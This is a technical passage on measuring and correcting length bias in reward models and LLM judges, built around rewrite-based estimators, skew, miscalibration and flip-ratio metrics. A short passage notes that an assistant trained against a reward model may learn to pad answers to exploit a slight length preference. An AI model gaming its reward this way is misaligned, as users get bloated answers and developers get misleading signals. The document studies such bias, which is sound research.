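The results should include a separate catch rate for each kind of error. Suppose a verifier catches 95% of changed numbers and 45% of dropped claims. In a test split evenly between the two, it catches 70% of the errors. If the rewriter's real errors are 80% dropped claims and 20% changed numbers, the verifier will catch only 55% of all errors.

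Seeded errors may also be more obvious than real ones, so people should read a random sample of real rewrites, both accepted and rejected, without knowing the verifier's decisions. Human readers are especially useful for finding omissions. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. The sample needs to be reasonably large, because even if readers find no errors in 100 accepted rewrites, the true error rate could still be about 3%.

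### How the remaining errors affect the results

Suppose a rewriter lengthens 1,000 answers and changes the meaning of 200 by adding useful claims. A verifier rejects 70% of those 200, which leaves 60. It also wrongly rejects 10% of the other 800, which leaves 720. Of the 780 rewrites that remain, 60 (7.7%) have a changed meaning.

Now suppose a judge has no length bias at all. It chooses the longer version 50% of the time when the meaning is the same, but 90% of the time when the longer version contains extra useful claims. If c is the share of altered rewrites in the final set, the measured preference for the longer version is

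$$0.5(1 - c) + 0.9c = 0.5 + 0.4c$$

With c = 0.077, this is 53.1%, so an unbiased judge appears slightly biased. The table compares this result with two others. The last row uses the rates that Fox and colleagues found for their single prompt, which come from a harder task and may be too pessimistic for short answers.

| Verifier | Altered rewrites left | Sound rewrites left | Altered share | Measured preference |
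|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20.0% | 58.0% |
| Catches 70%, wrongly rejects 10% | 60 | 720 | 7.7% | 53.1% |
| Catches 36.9%, wrongly rejects 6.2% | 126 | 750 | 14.4% | 55.8% |

Useful claims that go missing from shortened answers inflate the measured preference in the same way.

An effect of this size could matter for published results. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time. Under the assumptions above, unbiased models would do the same if about a quarter of the longer versions contained extra useful claims. Nobody has reported the actual share, so a preference of 60% is weak evidence of length bias until someone checks the rewrites.

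One check is to recalculate the preference using only pairs that people have confirmed as equivalent. With 200 such pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points. That is enough to test whether added claims explain most of a 10-point effect, but a 3-point effect would require more than 1,000 pairs.

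## Correcting for changes the rewriter makes by accident

Two versions of an answer can make the same claims and still differ in more than length. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) raises this concern about tests that use verbose rewrites, which may change an answer's fluency or style even when they add no information. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o shorten film reviews, it also removed stray HTML tags. If a reward model scores the shorter review higher, the cause could be its length or its cleaner formatting.

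RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), a method from Reber and colleagues, corrects for accidental changes without requiring the researcher to list them all, since a list would probably miss some. The rewriter changes each answer's length and then changes it back, and the researcher compares the scores of the two rewrites instead of comparing a rewrite with the original. Because both texts have passed through the rewriter, its accidental changes should affect both scores about equally and cancel out.

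### Three ways to estimate the effect of length

RATE uses terms from medical trials, and the treatment here is being long. The researcher labels each answer long or short using a threshold, such as a number of characters. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the average difference in reward between an answer's long and short versions when nothing else changes. The ATT is this average for answers that were originally long, and the ATU is the average for those that were originally short.

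Let R(y) be the reward for answer y, L(y) the rewriter's longer version of it, and S(y) the shorter version. The dataset has n₁ long answers and n₀ short ones. The naive estimator involves no rewriting and simply compares the two groups:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{y\ \text{long}} R(y) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{y\ \text{short}} R(y)$$

The single-rewrite estimator compares each answer with its own rewrite, so other differences between the two groups no longer distort the result:

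$$\hat\tau_{\text{single}}(y) = \begin{cases} R(L(y)) - R(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is short} \\ R(y) - R(S(y)) & \text{if } y \text{ is long} \end{cases}$$

The double-rewrite estimator replaces the original with a second rewrite:

$$\hat\tau_{\text{double}}(y) = \begin{cases} R(L(y)) - R(S(L(y))) & \text{if } y \text{ is short} \\ R(L(S(y))) - R(S(y)) & \text{if } y \text{ is long} \end{cases}$$

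For both rewriting methods, the average over the long answers estimates the ATT and the average over the short ones estimates the ATU. Weighting these two averages by each group's share of the answers gives the ATE.

In an invented example, a reward model gives a short, unpolished answer a score of 2.0. Being long raises a score by 0.3, and the polish that the rewriter adds by accident raises it by 0.6. A long answer that is equally unpolished therefore scores 2.3.

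| Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single rewrite reports | Double rewrite reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, 2.0 | Longer, 2.9 | Shorter again, 2.6 | 2.9 − 2.0 = 0.9 | 2.9 − 2.6 = 0.3 |
| Long, 2.3 | Shorter, 2.6 | Longer again, 2.9 | 2.3 − 2.6 = −0.3 | 2.9 − 2.6 = 0.3 |

The single rewrite triples the effect for the short answer and reverses its sign for the long one. In a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of answer, the two errors would cancel and the ATE would be correct. With 80% short answers, the single rewrite would give an estimate of 0.66. The double rewrite gives 0.3 in either case.

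Reber and colleagues extend the method to LLM judges, which compare two answers directly. The judge's verdict on the two rewrites replaces the subtraction. If the judge only picks a winner, the average verdict is the share of pairs in which it prefers the longer version. Later studies call this share skew.

### Why the errors cancel

The proof that the double rewrite works again divides an answer into its length W, the features Z that rewriting leaves alone, and the features ξ that it may change by accident. It depends on two assumptions:

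1. **Rewrite errors do not depend on direction.** Whether the rewriter lengthens or shortens a text, the accidental features of the result come from the same distribution. It also must not matter whether the input was an original or an earlier rewrite.
2. **Their effect on the reward is additive.** Polish is worth the same in a long answer as in a short one. In symbols, the reward is a sum of two parts, where x is the prompt:

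$$R = R_{W,Z}(x, W, Z) + R_{\xi}(x, \xi)$$

The first part allows length to matter more for some topics than for others. Only the accidental features have to act separately.

Take a short answer, write W = 1 for long and W = 0 for short, and let ξ₁ and ξ₂ be the accidental features after the first and second rewrites. The double rewrite then reports

$$\big[R_{W,Z}(x,1,Z) - R_{W,Z}(x,0,Z)\big] + \big[R_{\xi}(x,\xi_1) - R_{\xi}(x,\xi_2)\big]$$

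The first bracket is the effect of length. The second averages to zero because ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the same distribution. With a single rewrite, the original's accidental features would replace ξ₂ in the second bracket. These come from whoever wrote the original, so the bracket need not average to zero.

Reber and colleagues prove from this that the double-rewrite estimates of the ATT, ATU and ATE are unbiased, meaning correct on average. The estimates are also consistent, and their error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of answers, so four times as many answers roughly halve it. The theorem also requires rewards within fixed limits and answers drawn independently from a population that includes both long and short ones.

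The theorem is about averages, so the result for any one answer can be far off. For example, the second rewrite may happen to be clumsier than the first.

### How much the second rewrite can change the result

Reber and colleagues publish the scores of eight randomly chosen answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit. GPT-4o rewrote each answer twice, and the reward model ArmoRM scored all three versions. The table shows each estimator's results for these answers, with all reward differences multiplied by 1,000. The last column is the second rewrite's score minus the original's.

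| Topic of the answer | Original | Single rewrite | Double rewrite | Change over the round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls in shooting games | Short | 37.9 | 7.3 | +30.6 |
| Solid-state drives | Short | 39.7 | 10.3 | +29.4 |
| Aluminium foil in the sun | Short | 16.8 | −8.7 | +25.5 |
| Industry and communism | Short | 21.9 | 7.5 | +14.4 |
| Baseball and cricket | Long | 7.6 | −7.5 | −15.1 |
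| Gravity | Long | 1.7 | 5.4 | +3.7 |
| The website Digg | Long | 23.8 | −3.4 | −27.2 |
| Bombing a hurricane | Long | 0.9 | 5.4 | +4.5 |
| **Average** | | **18.8** | **2.0** | |

Being long helps all eight answers by the single-rewrite estimate, but by the double-rewrite estimate it helps five and hurts three, and the average effect is about a ninth as large. Eight answers are too few to estimate the effect itself, but the gap between the methods is consistent with the full ELI5 experiment, where their estimates of the ATE, ATT and ATU were also very different.

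Another answer, which Reber and colleagues print in full, explains why shaking our limbs after a stretch feels good. The original has 71 words and scores 0.113. The longer rewrite has 117 words and scores 0.127, so the single rewrite suggests that ArmoRM rewards length. But when the longer version is rewritten to be shorter again, it has 56 words and scores 0.138, so the double rewrite suggests that ArmoRM penalizes length.

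One possible reason for the rise is a grammar correction. The original answer says, ungrammatically, that nerves resist a stretch "by opposing muscles to contract". GPT-4o changed this to "by causing the opposing muscles to contract" when it lengthened the answer, and the second rewrite kept the correction.

The round trip did not restore the original length, though. The texts compared are 117 and 71 words long with a single rewrite, and 117 and 56 with a double rewrite. GPT-4o was asked only for a longer or shorter answer, so the "effect of length" here is the effect of whatever change in length it happened to make. A researcher should report the average length of both rewrites next to the estimate.

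### Tests with a known answer

The true effect of length on a real reward model's scores is unknown, so Reber and colleagues also built tests in which they knew roughly what the effect should be.

One test measured whether starting a film review with a vowel changes its reward, which it should hardly do. Typos were added to the reviews that started with a vowel. When GPT-4o rewrote these reviews so that they no longer did, it tended to correct the typos too. Comparing each original with a single rewrite therefore makes the vowel appear to lower the reward, because the rewrite tends to have fewer typos.

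Reber and colleagues report the scores of four reviews that started with a vowel. The average estimated effect of the vowel is −0.018 with a single rewrite and 0.0001 with a double rewrite. In one review, GPT-4o corrected typos only in the first sentence, but the double-rewrite estimate was still near zero because both rewrites contained the same remaining typos.

The other test used length as the treatment and a sentiment classifier as the reward model. The classifier, a version of the small language model DistilBERT, scores how positive a film review is. Because it is very accurate, Reber and colleagues assumed that length has almost no effect on its score. They then drew samples of about 9,150 reviews, each with a stronger link between length and sentiment than the last. In the first sample, half of the positive reviews were long. In the final one, all the positive reviews were long and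 all the negative ones were short.

A perfect classifier would score positive reviews 1 and negative ones 0, regardless of length. The naive estimate of length's effect would still rise from 0 in the first dataset to 0.5 once 75% of the positive reviews and 25% of the negative ones were long, and to 1 in the last dataset. For DistilBERT, the naive estimate did rise to a large value, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

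In a third experiment, Reber and colleagues estimated how helpfulness affects ArmoRM's scores on 5,148 answers while they linked helpfulness more and more closely to complexity. The true effect was unknown, but the estimate should have stayed constant. The naive estimate rose. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed nearly constant, and the double rewrite's varied less.

These tests support RATE's two main claims, that rewriting removes misleading correlations in the dataset and that a second rewrite corrects for polish the rewriter adds by accident. They don't test the most likely problem with length, which is that the rewriter may add information when it makes a text longer. If GPT-4o lengthens a review by adding where the film was shot, a sentiment classifier's score will hardly change, but the extra fact may well change the score from a reward model trained to score helpful answers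 highly.

### When lengthening adds a claim

The two assumptions are less plausible for length than for many other features. Lengthening tends to add claims and shortening tends to drop them, so the errors depend on direction. He and colleagues did not study length, but their ratings also suggest some dependence on direction, since direct rewriting scored lower when it removed a trait than when it added one.

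The table again uses the invented short answer that scores 2.0. The true effect of length is 0.3 in every row, and only the rewriter's other changes vary.

| Other changes | Lengthened version | Shortened back | Double rewrite reports | Change over the round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish worth 0.6 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.3 | +0.6 |
| The same polish, and a claim worth 0.4 that shortening removes | 3.3 | 2.6 | 0.7 | +0.6 |
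| The same polish, and a claim worth 0.4 that shortening keeps | 3.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | +1.0 |
| Polish worth 0.6 in a short text and 0.9 in a long one | 3.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| Polish worth 0.6 after one rewrite and 0.8 after two | 2.9 | 2.8 | 0.1 | +0.8 |

A claim that the rewriter adds doesn't bias the estimate if it stays in both rewrites. If shortening removes the claim, the estimated effect of length includes the claim's value and comes out at 0.7. Using more answers doesn't reduce this error, because it occurs in every pair. In general, the double rewrite cancels only the changes that survive the second rewrite.

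Bharadwaj and colleagues also used the double rewrite. Their longer sample answer about exercise contains extra claims, which would count towards the effect of length in the same way.

The error can also go the other way. In an example from Reber and colleagues, GPT-4o lengthened the short question "When was the last time you compared an Orc IRL to WoW?" to ask about "the last occasion on which you drew a comparison". The score fell from 0.14 to 0.12, then rose to 0.16 when GPT-4o shortened the question again. Lengthening added stiff wording and shortening removed it, so the double rewrite counts a drop that awkward prose may have caused as an effect of length.

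The fourth row drops the assumption that polish is worth the same at any length. This assumption could easily fail, because a longer answer has more text to polish. In the last row, the second rewrite adds more polish than the first. For an answer that was originally long, this would raise the estimate to 0.5 instead of lowering it to 0.1, so the errors would cancel in a dataset with equal numbers of long and short answers. The answer about stretching may be an example of the last row, because its score rose both when the first rewrite lengthened it and when the second shortened it.

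The best protection against the error in the second row is to have a verifier compare the two rewrites with each other. Checking only the second rewrite against the original can miss the error, because the added claim is gone by then. Reber and colleagues relied on reading samples of the rewrites and adjusting the instructions. They also didn't give the rewriter the question being answered, which they consider acceptable for length. But without the question, the rewriter may cut details the reader needs when it shortens an answer.

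### The round trip as a check on the rewriter

The second rewrite also tests the rewriter, which is why Nikolaos Ignatiadis originally suggested it to Reber and colleagues. If the rewriter changed only length, an answer lengthened and then shortened again should score about the same as the original. A consistent difference in score means that rewriting has altered something else that affects the reward model's output.

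In the eight ELI5 answers, the round trip raised the scores of the short originals by an average of 0.025 and lowered those of the long originals by 0.0085. Polish alone would explain this if the long originals were already better written, but so would added and lost claims. A short answer that gains a claim when lengthened may keep it when shortened again, and a long answer that loses a claim when shortened may not regain it when lengthened again. Only reading the texts can show which explanation is right.

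Checking whether a round trip changes the score can miss a harmful error and flag a harmless one. In the invented example, the round trip raises the score by 0.6 whether or not the rewriter adds a claim and then removes it, even though the added claim more than doubles the estimated effect. If the rewriter keeps the claim when shortening, the round trip raises the score by 1.0, but the estimate is correct.

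A second rewrite can also resemble an earlier text because language models tend to return to wording they have used before, which makes the rewriter look more faithful than it is. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. The paraphrases soon began to alternate between two similar groups of wordings. GPT-4o's texts had an average similarity of 0.81 to those from two rounds earlier, on a scale where 1 means identical. Switching between models or prompts didn't stop the pattern.

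The alternation is also a small problem for the first assumption. If odd and even rounds differ consistently in wording, the first and second rewrites don't come from quite the same distribution. Wang and colleagues studied paraphrases, which aren't meant to change length, so the size of the problem for RATE is unknown.

More rounds of rewriting would not make the check more reliable. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes how errors build up when models repeatedly translate a text from English into another language and back. More restrictive prompts and less random sampling reduced the distortion, so both should help with length rewrites too.

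### What RATE found about length bias

Reber and colleagues applied RATE to three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench at the time, and the results differed from those of the naive method. For FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, the effect of length was much smaller than in the naive comparison. OffsetBias, whose developers designed it to fix several suspected biases in FsfairX, had no remaining length bias but penalised complex answers. ArmoRM neither had a length bias nor penalised complex answers.

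Reber and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations may have exaggerated the length bias of FsfairX, because longer answers in the test data were better in other ways. The problem of added claims doesn't weaken this conclusion much. If lengthening adds useful claims that shortening removes, RATE's estimate of the effect of length is too high, and the real effect is even smaller. Stiff wording in the longer versions is a more serious objection, because it could hide a real preference for length.

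The result also weakens any claim of length bias that rests only on a correlation. But it does not show that the reward models of Singhal and colleagues were unbiased. RATE tested different models trained on different data, and Singhal and colleagues also had evidence from using their reward models to train an assistant.

An average effect near zero can also result from large effects that cancel out, such as a preference for longer explanations and one for shorter replies to simple questions. An assistant in training could still learn to pad its explanations.

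Even a small effect can matter once developers train an assistant against the reward model. Padding an answer is easier than improving it, so training may repeatedly exploit a slight preference for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback greatly amplifies a slight preference for longer answers in the data. RATE measures how the reward model scores the answers in a dataset, but training can push the assistant towards answers much longer than any in that dataset.

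The direction of the bias also varies between models. Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models, trained to have no length bias, overcorrect and penalise long answers. Their proposed adjustment changes one such model's rewards for long answers by up to 20%. A finding about length bias therefore applies only to the reward model tested, and each new version needs its own measurement.

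## Measuring a reward model's length preference with rewritten pairs

Researchers have used rewritten answers to measure length preference in three main ways. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared models' choices with human votes on the same pairs. Kim and colleagues tested whether a model still prefers the same answer when the length of one answer in the pair changes. Fein and colleagues used maths problems, where a program can check which answer is correct. Across these studies, some reward models favoured longer answers and others penalised them.

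### Skew and the human baseline

Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the altered version of an answer, which here is the longer one. For pair i, let dᵢ be the longer version's score minus the shorter version's. With N pairs,

$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[d_i > 0]$$

The symbol 𝟙 stands for 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 when it is false.

Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena and had GPT-4o answer each one as helpfully as it could. As in RATE, GPT-4o lengthened each answer and then shortened the longer version, and four reward models scored both rewrites. Three people also read each pair, chose the better version or declared a tie, and explained their choice in writing.

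Removing ties and split votes left 89 pairs. People preferred the longer version in 30 of them (33.7%), while the reward models preferred it 60.1% of the time on average.

A reward model is supposed to predict what people prefer, so how often it chooses the longer version should be compared with how often people do. A target of 50% would be right if readers didn't care which version they got, but these readers preferred the shorter version about two thirds of the time. The reward models chose the longer version 26 points more often than the readers did, compared with 10 points above a 50% target. If readers preferred the longer version, for example because they were beginners who wanted instructions spelled out, a model that chose it half the time would be biased against length. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) takes a similar position on LLM judges and criticises earlier lists of biases for lacking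 a strong basis in human preferences.

The human baseline also weakens the objection that GPT-4o may have added useful claims to the longer versions. People read the same pairs and still usually preferred the shorter version, so any added claims can explain the gap between models and people only if the raters undervalued them.

With 89 pairs, the 95% interval for the human rate runs from about 25% to 44%, and the interval for the reward models could be as wide as 50% to 70%. The sample is barely large enough to distinguish the models' rate from 50%, but the models clearly differ from people.

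All four reward models were trained on the same preference data, published by the developer Skywork, so their average is weak evidence about models trained on other data. The experiment also covers only one direction of rewriting, because GPT-4o lengthened every answer first.

### Miscalibration and disagreement between raters

Skew can match the human rate even when a model and people disagree about individual pairs. If each prefers the longer version in 34 of 100 pairs, but never in the same ones, their rates are identical and they disagree on 68 pairs. Miscalibration counts these disagreements. Let hᵢ be 1 if most raters preferred the longer version of pair i and 0 if most preferred the shorter one. Then

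$$\text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\mathbb{1}[d_i > 0] - h_i\big|$$

Across the five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. For length, the published confidence intervals imply a disagreement rate of about 42%. Combining this rate with the two preference rates gives an approximate breakdown of the pairs, averaged over the four reward models.

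| | People prefer the longer version | People prefer the shorter version |
|---|---|---|
| Model prefers the longer version | 26% | 34% |
| Model prefers the shorter version | 8% | 32% |

In about four fifths of the disagreements, the model chose the longer version and people chose the shorter one. If g is the gap between the two preference rates and m is the miscalibration, the 95% interval for the gap is roughly

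$$g \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{m - g^2}{N}}$$

With g = 0.264, m = 0.42 and N = 89, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 14 to 39 points, so the gap's direction is much more certain than its size.

Disagreement among the raters limits what miscalibration can show. Their agreement rate on length was 71.9%, the lowest of the five features. A pair scores 1 when all three raters agree and two thirds when only two do, so the rate can't fall below 66.7%. At 71.9%, the raters were unanimous on 14 of the 89 pairs. Three raters choosing at random between the two answers would average 75%, or about 71% if they also chose "Tie" a third of the time.

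The raters therefore agreed about individual pairs no more often than by chance. Much of the 42% could be noise in the human labels, and even an ideal reward model would have a high miscalibration on this test. The gap in preference rates is more reliable because random votes pull the human rate towards 50%. If some raters voted carelessly, careful readers probably preferred the longer version in even less than 33.7% of cases. A study of length needs more than three raters per pair to measure miscalibration well.

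Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as LLM judges. The judges generally chose the altered versions more often than people did, and they differed most from people on length and vagueness. So the problem extends beyond models that output a score, although newer judges would need their own test.

The judges could also declare a tie, so their skew depends on how ties are counted. Suppose that in 100 pairs a judge picks the longer version 45 times, picks the shorter one 35 times, and declares a tie 20 times. The formula above gives a skew of 45%, because it counts a tie as a vote for the shorter version. Excluding ties gives 56%, and counting each as half a vote gives 55%. The judge seems to favour short answers by the first method and long answers by the other two.

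### The flip ratio

Kim and colleagues compare a model with its own earlier choice instead of with people. They record which answer in a pair the model prefers, A or B. Then they replace one answer with a content-fixed rewrite that is about as long as the other answer, and check whether the preference reverses. After repeating this with several rewrites, they calculate

$$F = \frac{\text{number of comparisons in which the preference reverses}}{\text{number of comparisons}}$$

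A pair counts as length-biased if F is above 0.5. In the bread example, shortening A and lengthening B each reversed the model's choice, so F = 1. If only one had reversed it, F would be 0.5 and the pair would not count as biased.

Kim and colleagues used OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open language model, for scoring and flagged 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47.4%). Most flip ratios were close to 0 or 1, and the threshold of 0.5 lies in the dip between these peaks. With so many pairs, the margin of error from sampling is only about 0.4 percentage points, so the uncertainty is mainly about what a flip means.

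A flip may mean that the rewrite was worse. If A′ is clumsy or has lost a claim, a model that scores only quality should no longer score it above B. Using several rewrites per pair protects against an occasional bad one, but not against a fault they share. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the rewrites, and each was compared with an answer that GPT-4o-mini had not rewritten. If the scorer gave low scores to GPT-4o-mini's style, every shortened version of a winning answer could lose. This would also produce flip ratios near 1, so the two peaks don't show that length was the cause.

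Flips also depend on how close the original scores were. Suppose shortening any answer lowers its score by 0.5 points. Shortening the winner will then flip a pair with an original gap of 0.2 but not one with a gap of 1.0, although the bias is the same in both. A dataset full of pairs with close scores will therefore have more flips than one with clear winners.

Even a scorer that ignored the text would produce many flips. If A, B and A′ all receive independent random scores and A beats B, then A′ is equally likely to rank first, second or third. It falls below B one time in three, so the expected flip ratio is 33%. A flip ratio therefore needs a comparison group, although random scores can't explain the whole result because they would not produce a peak near 1.

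A suitable control group would be paraphrases that keep the meaning and length the same. If 30% of comparisons flip after such a paraphrase and 47% flip after a change in length, then only 17 percentage points can be attributed to length. Kim and colleagues' length-fixed rewrites can't serve as this control because they change the content.

The formula also doesn't distinguish a preference for longer answers from a preference for shorter ones. A model that penalises length might prefer B to a longer answer A, then reverse its choice once A is as short as B. That flip counts the same as one caused by a preference for longer answers. Kim and colleagues describe length bias as a case in which the model first prefers the longer answer, so the flip ratio needs separate figures for pairs where the model first preferred the longer answer and pairs where it first preferred the shorter one.

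The choice of scorer is another weakness. Kim and colleagues call OpenLLaMA-3B a reference reward model, but they describe no training on preference pairs before this step. A plain language model has no layer that outputs a reward. If they added one without training it, its scores would have little to do with quality, and the 47.4% would be poor evidence about the reward models that developers use. Scoring the same rewrites with a trained reward model would resolve this doubt.

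### Maths solutions of different lengths

Fein and colleagues use neither human raters nor a model's earlier choice. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct try each problem in GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, 100 times. For each problem, they made a triplet by taking one correct and one incorrect solution from these attempts and adding a longer version of the correct one. The concise correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184, and the verbose correct ones 477.

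If C, I and V are these three solutions and r is the reward, the two accuracies are

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{concise}} = P\big(r(C) > r(I)\big), \qquad \text{Acc}_{\text{verbose}} = P\big(r(V) > r(I)\big)$$

The effect of verbosity is the second minus the first. It should be close to zero, because the correct solution should score higher than the wrong one at either length. People may prefer the concise solution, so a reward model can still score C above V, as long as it doesn't score a wrong solution above V.

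The table shows the results for five reward models. DeBERTa, from the OpenAssistant project, is older than the other four. The last column gives the average correlation between reward and length among solutions to the same problem. These solutions come from a separate experiment, in which a smaller Llama model wrote 64 solutions to each of 807 problems without any instruction about length.

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise | Accuracy, verbose | Change in points | Reward–length correlation, ordinary solutions |
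|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | 0.297 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | 0.030 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | −0.005 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | 0.022 |

DeBERTa's 83.7% accuracy probably reflects a preference for length rather than good performance. When the two solutions were similar in length, the model did no better than guessing, so it had little ability to recognise correct maths. Its accuracy rose because the correct solution was now much longer than the incorrect one. It would probably have done very badly if the incorrect solution had been the verbose one.

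The four newer models changed in the opposite direction. AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 81.2% to 56.2%, so verbosity reversed at least 31% of its originally correct choices. Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training. The developers curated the data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

The Skywork models fit this explanation. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models trained on an earlier version of Skywork's data, and those models favoured longer answers. Three of the four newer models here are from Skywork's second generation, and they penalised the verbose solutions. But the two studies also used different tasks. Extra words may do less harm in an answer to an everyday question than in a maths solution, where each added step is another chance to make a mistake. Testing both generations on the same pairs would separate the effect of training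 from that of the task.

### Is the penalty for length or for something else?

The added explanation changed the content of the verbose solutions as well as their length. If judges prefer longer answers mainly for their information, as Hu and colleagues argue, a fuller explanation should have raised the reward. It did with DeBERTa but not with the newer models. If those models respond to content, they may have treated the additions as distracting or wrong.

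Style is another possible cause. A school maths problem rarely needs 477 words, so few solutions in the training data may resemble these rewrites. The verbose solutions also went through a rewriting step that the other two did not, and the same model can write quite differently when it stretches a finished solution to nearly three times its length.

The results for ordinary solutions support this concern. Among solutions that varied in length naturally, the four newer models' rewards had almost no correlation with length. On RewardBench2, a later version of RewardBench, the correlations were positive, from 0.27 to 0.47. These correlations make it less likely that the newer models penalise every extra word, because such a penalty should have produced negative correlations unless longer answers also tended to be better.

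The evidence for a real length penalty is strongest for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Its accuracy fell furthest, and it was the only one of the five whose rewards correlated negatively with length among answers to the same AlpacaEval instruction, though only weakly (−0.061). For the newer models as a group, the evidence shows that heavily expanded maths solutions get lower rewards, but it doesn't settle whether moderately longer answers do too.

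A fourth solution, verbose and incorrect, would help to find the cause. Suppose the concise correct solution scores 3.0, the concise incorrect one 2.0 and the verbose correct one 1.5. If expanding the incorrect solution lowers its score to 0.5, verbosity reduces the score by 1.5 points whether or not the solution is correct. If the expanded incorrect solution still scores 2.0, only the correct solution loses points when expanded, and the rewriter may have introduced mistakes into it.

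Two more versions would separate the effect of length from the effects of explanation and style. One is a correct 477-word solution that only restates its steps. If it loses as much reward as the explained version, the added explanation isn't the cause. The other is the verbose solution shortened back to about 171 words. If its score returns to that of the original, the rewriting probably left no lasting flaws in the solution. Testing solutions of 250 and 350 words as well would show whether the penalty grows steadily or appears only at extreme lengths.

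### What to report

A single percentage is hard to interpret without the details behind it. A report on length preference should include at least the following:

1. **Sample size.** Give the number of prompts, pairs and rewrites per pair, and the number that failed each check. For a rate near 50%, 100 pairs give a 95% margin of about 10 points, 400 give 5 and 2,400 give 2.
2. **Confidence intervals.** Nine rewrites of one answer are not nine independent observations. The simplest solution is to draw whole prompts at random many times, with replacement, and recalculate the result for each draw.
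3. **Ties.** State how many ties each judge and the human raters declared, and how the calculation treats them. Exact ties are rare for reward models, so also give the average difference in score, since skew counts a lead of 0.01 the same as a lead of 2.
4. **The standard of comparison.** Give the human rate on the same pairs, with the number of raters and their agreement. For flip ratios, give the rate for paraphrases of the same length. For maths or code, give the accuracy at the original length.
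5. **Direction.** Separate answers that the rewriter lengthened first from those it shortened first.
6. **Original length.** Separate short originals from long ones, and give the actual lengths after rewriting.

The invented results below are for one reward model and 1,200 pairs, with ties removed. The last column is the model's rate minus the human rate, with a 95% interval from the earlier formula.

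| Original length | First rewrite | Pairs | Ties removed | Model prefers longer | People prefer longer | Miscalibration | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 words | Longer | 300 | 31 | 66% | 48% | 38% | 18 (11 to 25) |
| Under 100 words | Shorter | 300 | 28 | 62% | 46% | 36% | 16 (9 to 23) |
| 100 words or more | Longer | 300 | 22 | 41% | 30% | 33% | 11 (5 to 17) |
| 100 words or more | Shorter | 300 | 40 | 35% | 37% | 30% | −2 (−8 to 4) |

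Over all 1,200 pairs, the model prefers the longer version 51% of the time, while people prefer it only 40% of the time. The model would look unbiased if it were compared with a target of 50% instead of with people. Its excess preference over people is largest for short originals.

Splitting the data into more groups leaves fewer pairs in each. A regression can use all the pairs at once, as *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) proposes for estimating several judge biases together with the main result of an evaluation. For length, a simple version would be

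$$P(\text{longer version wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\alpha + \beta \log\frac{L_{\text{long}}}{L_{\text{short}}} + \gamma\, w + u\right)$$

The two L's are the lengths of the two versions, w is 1 if the rewriter lengthened the answer first and 0 otherwise, and u accounts for differences between prompts. A positive β means the longer version wins more often as the difference in length grows. A large α with β near zero would suggest an effect of something that every longer version shares regardless of its length, such as a stiffer tone. Fitting the same regression to the human votes gives the values of α and β that the reward model should match.

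## Training a reward model on rewritten pairs

A developer can also add rewritten answers to the training data, so that the reward model stops scoring answers higher just for being longer. Kaushik and colleagues used a similar method with edited film reviews, but preference pairs are harder to label. A review edited from positive to negative has an obvious new label, whereas if a rewriter shortens the winning answer in a pair, someone has to decide whether it is still better than the other answer.

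The two main recipes differ in how they label the rewritten pairs. Kim and colleagues (AAAI proceedings, March 2026) use a model to assign the label, while Bharadwaj and colleagues keep the dataset's original one. Both recipes reduced the preference for longer answers, but there is little evidence that either made a reward model better at recognising good answers.

### The two recipes

Kim and colleagues turn 50,000 preference pairs into training data in five steps:

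1. GPT-4o-mini writes about 945,000 rewrites of the answers, roughly half of them content-fixed and half length-fixed.
2. OpenLLaMA-3B scores the answers. The dataset's own labels play no further part. The 23,651 pairs with a flip ratio above 0.5 go on to the next step.
3. From these pairs, they keep the 198,778 content-fixed rewrites that reversed the scorer's choice. The answer that wins at matched length becomes the chosen one, so in the bread example B is chosen and A′ rejected.
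4. They add 213,699 length-fixed rewrites, each marked as worse than its original. Here A is chosen and A″ rejected.
5. Removing duplicates leaves 412,286 triplets, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer.

They then train reward models with the loss

$$\max\big(0,\; 0.5 - r(\text{chosen}) + r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

If B scores 1.3 and A′ scores 1.1, the loss is 0.3. Once the gap reaches 0.5, the pair no longer affects training.

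Each flagged pair supplies about 17 triplets. Kim and colleagues set aside a random 5% of the triplets to decide when to stop training, so almost every held-out triplet comes from the same pair as some triplets in the training set. A low loss on the held-out triplets is therefore weak evidence that the model will do well on new prompts.

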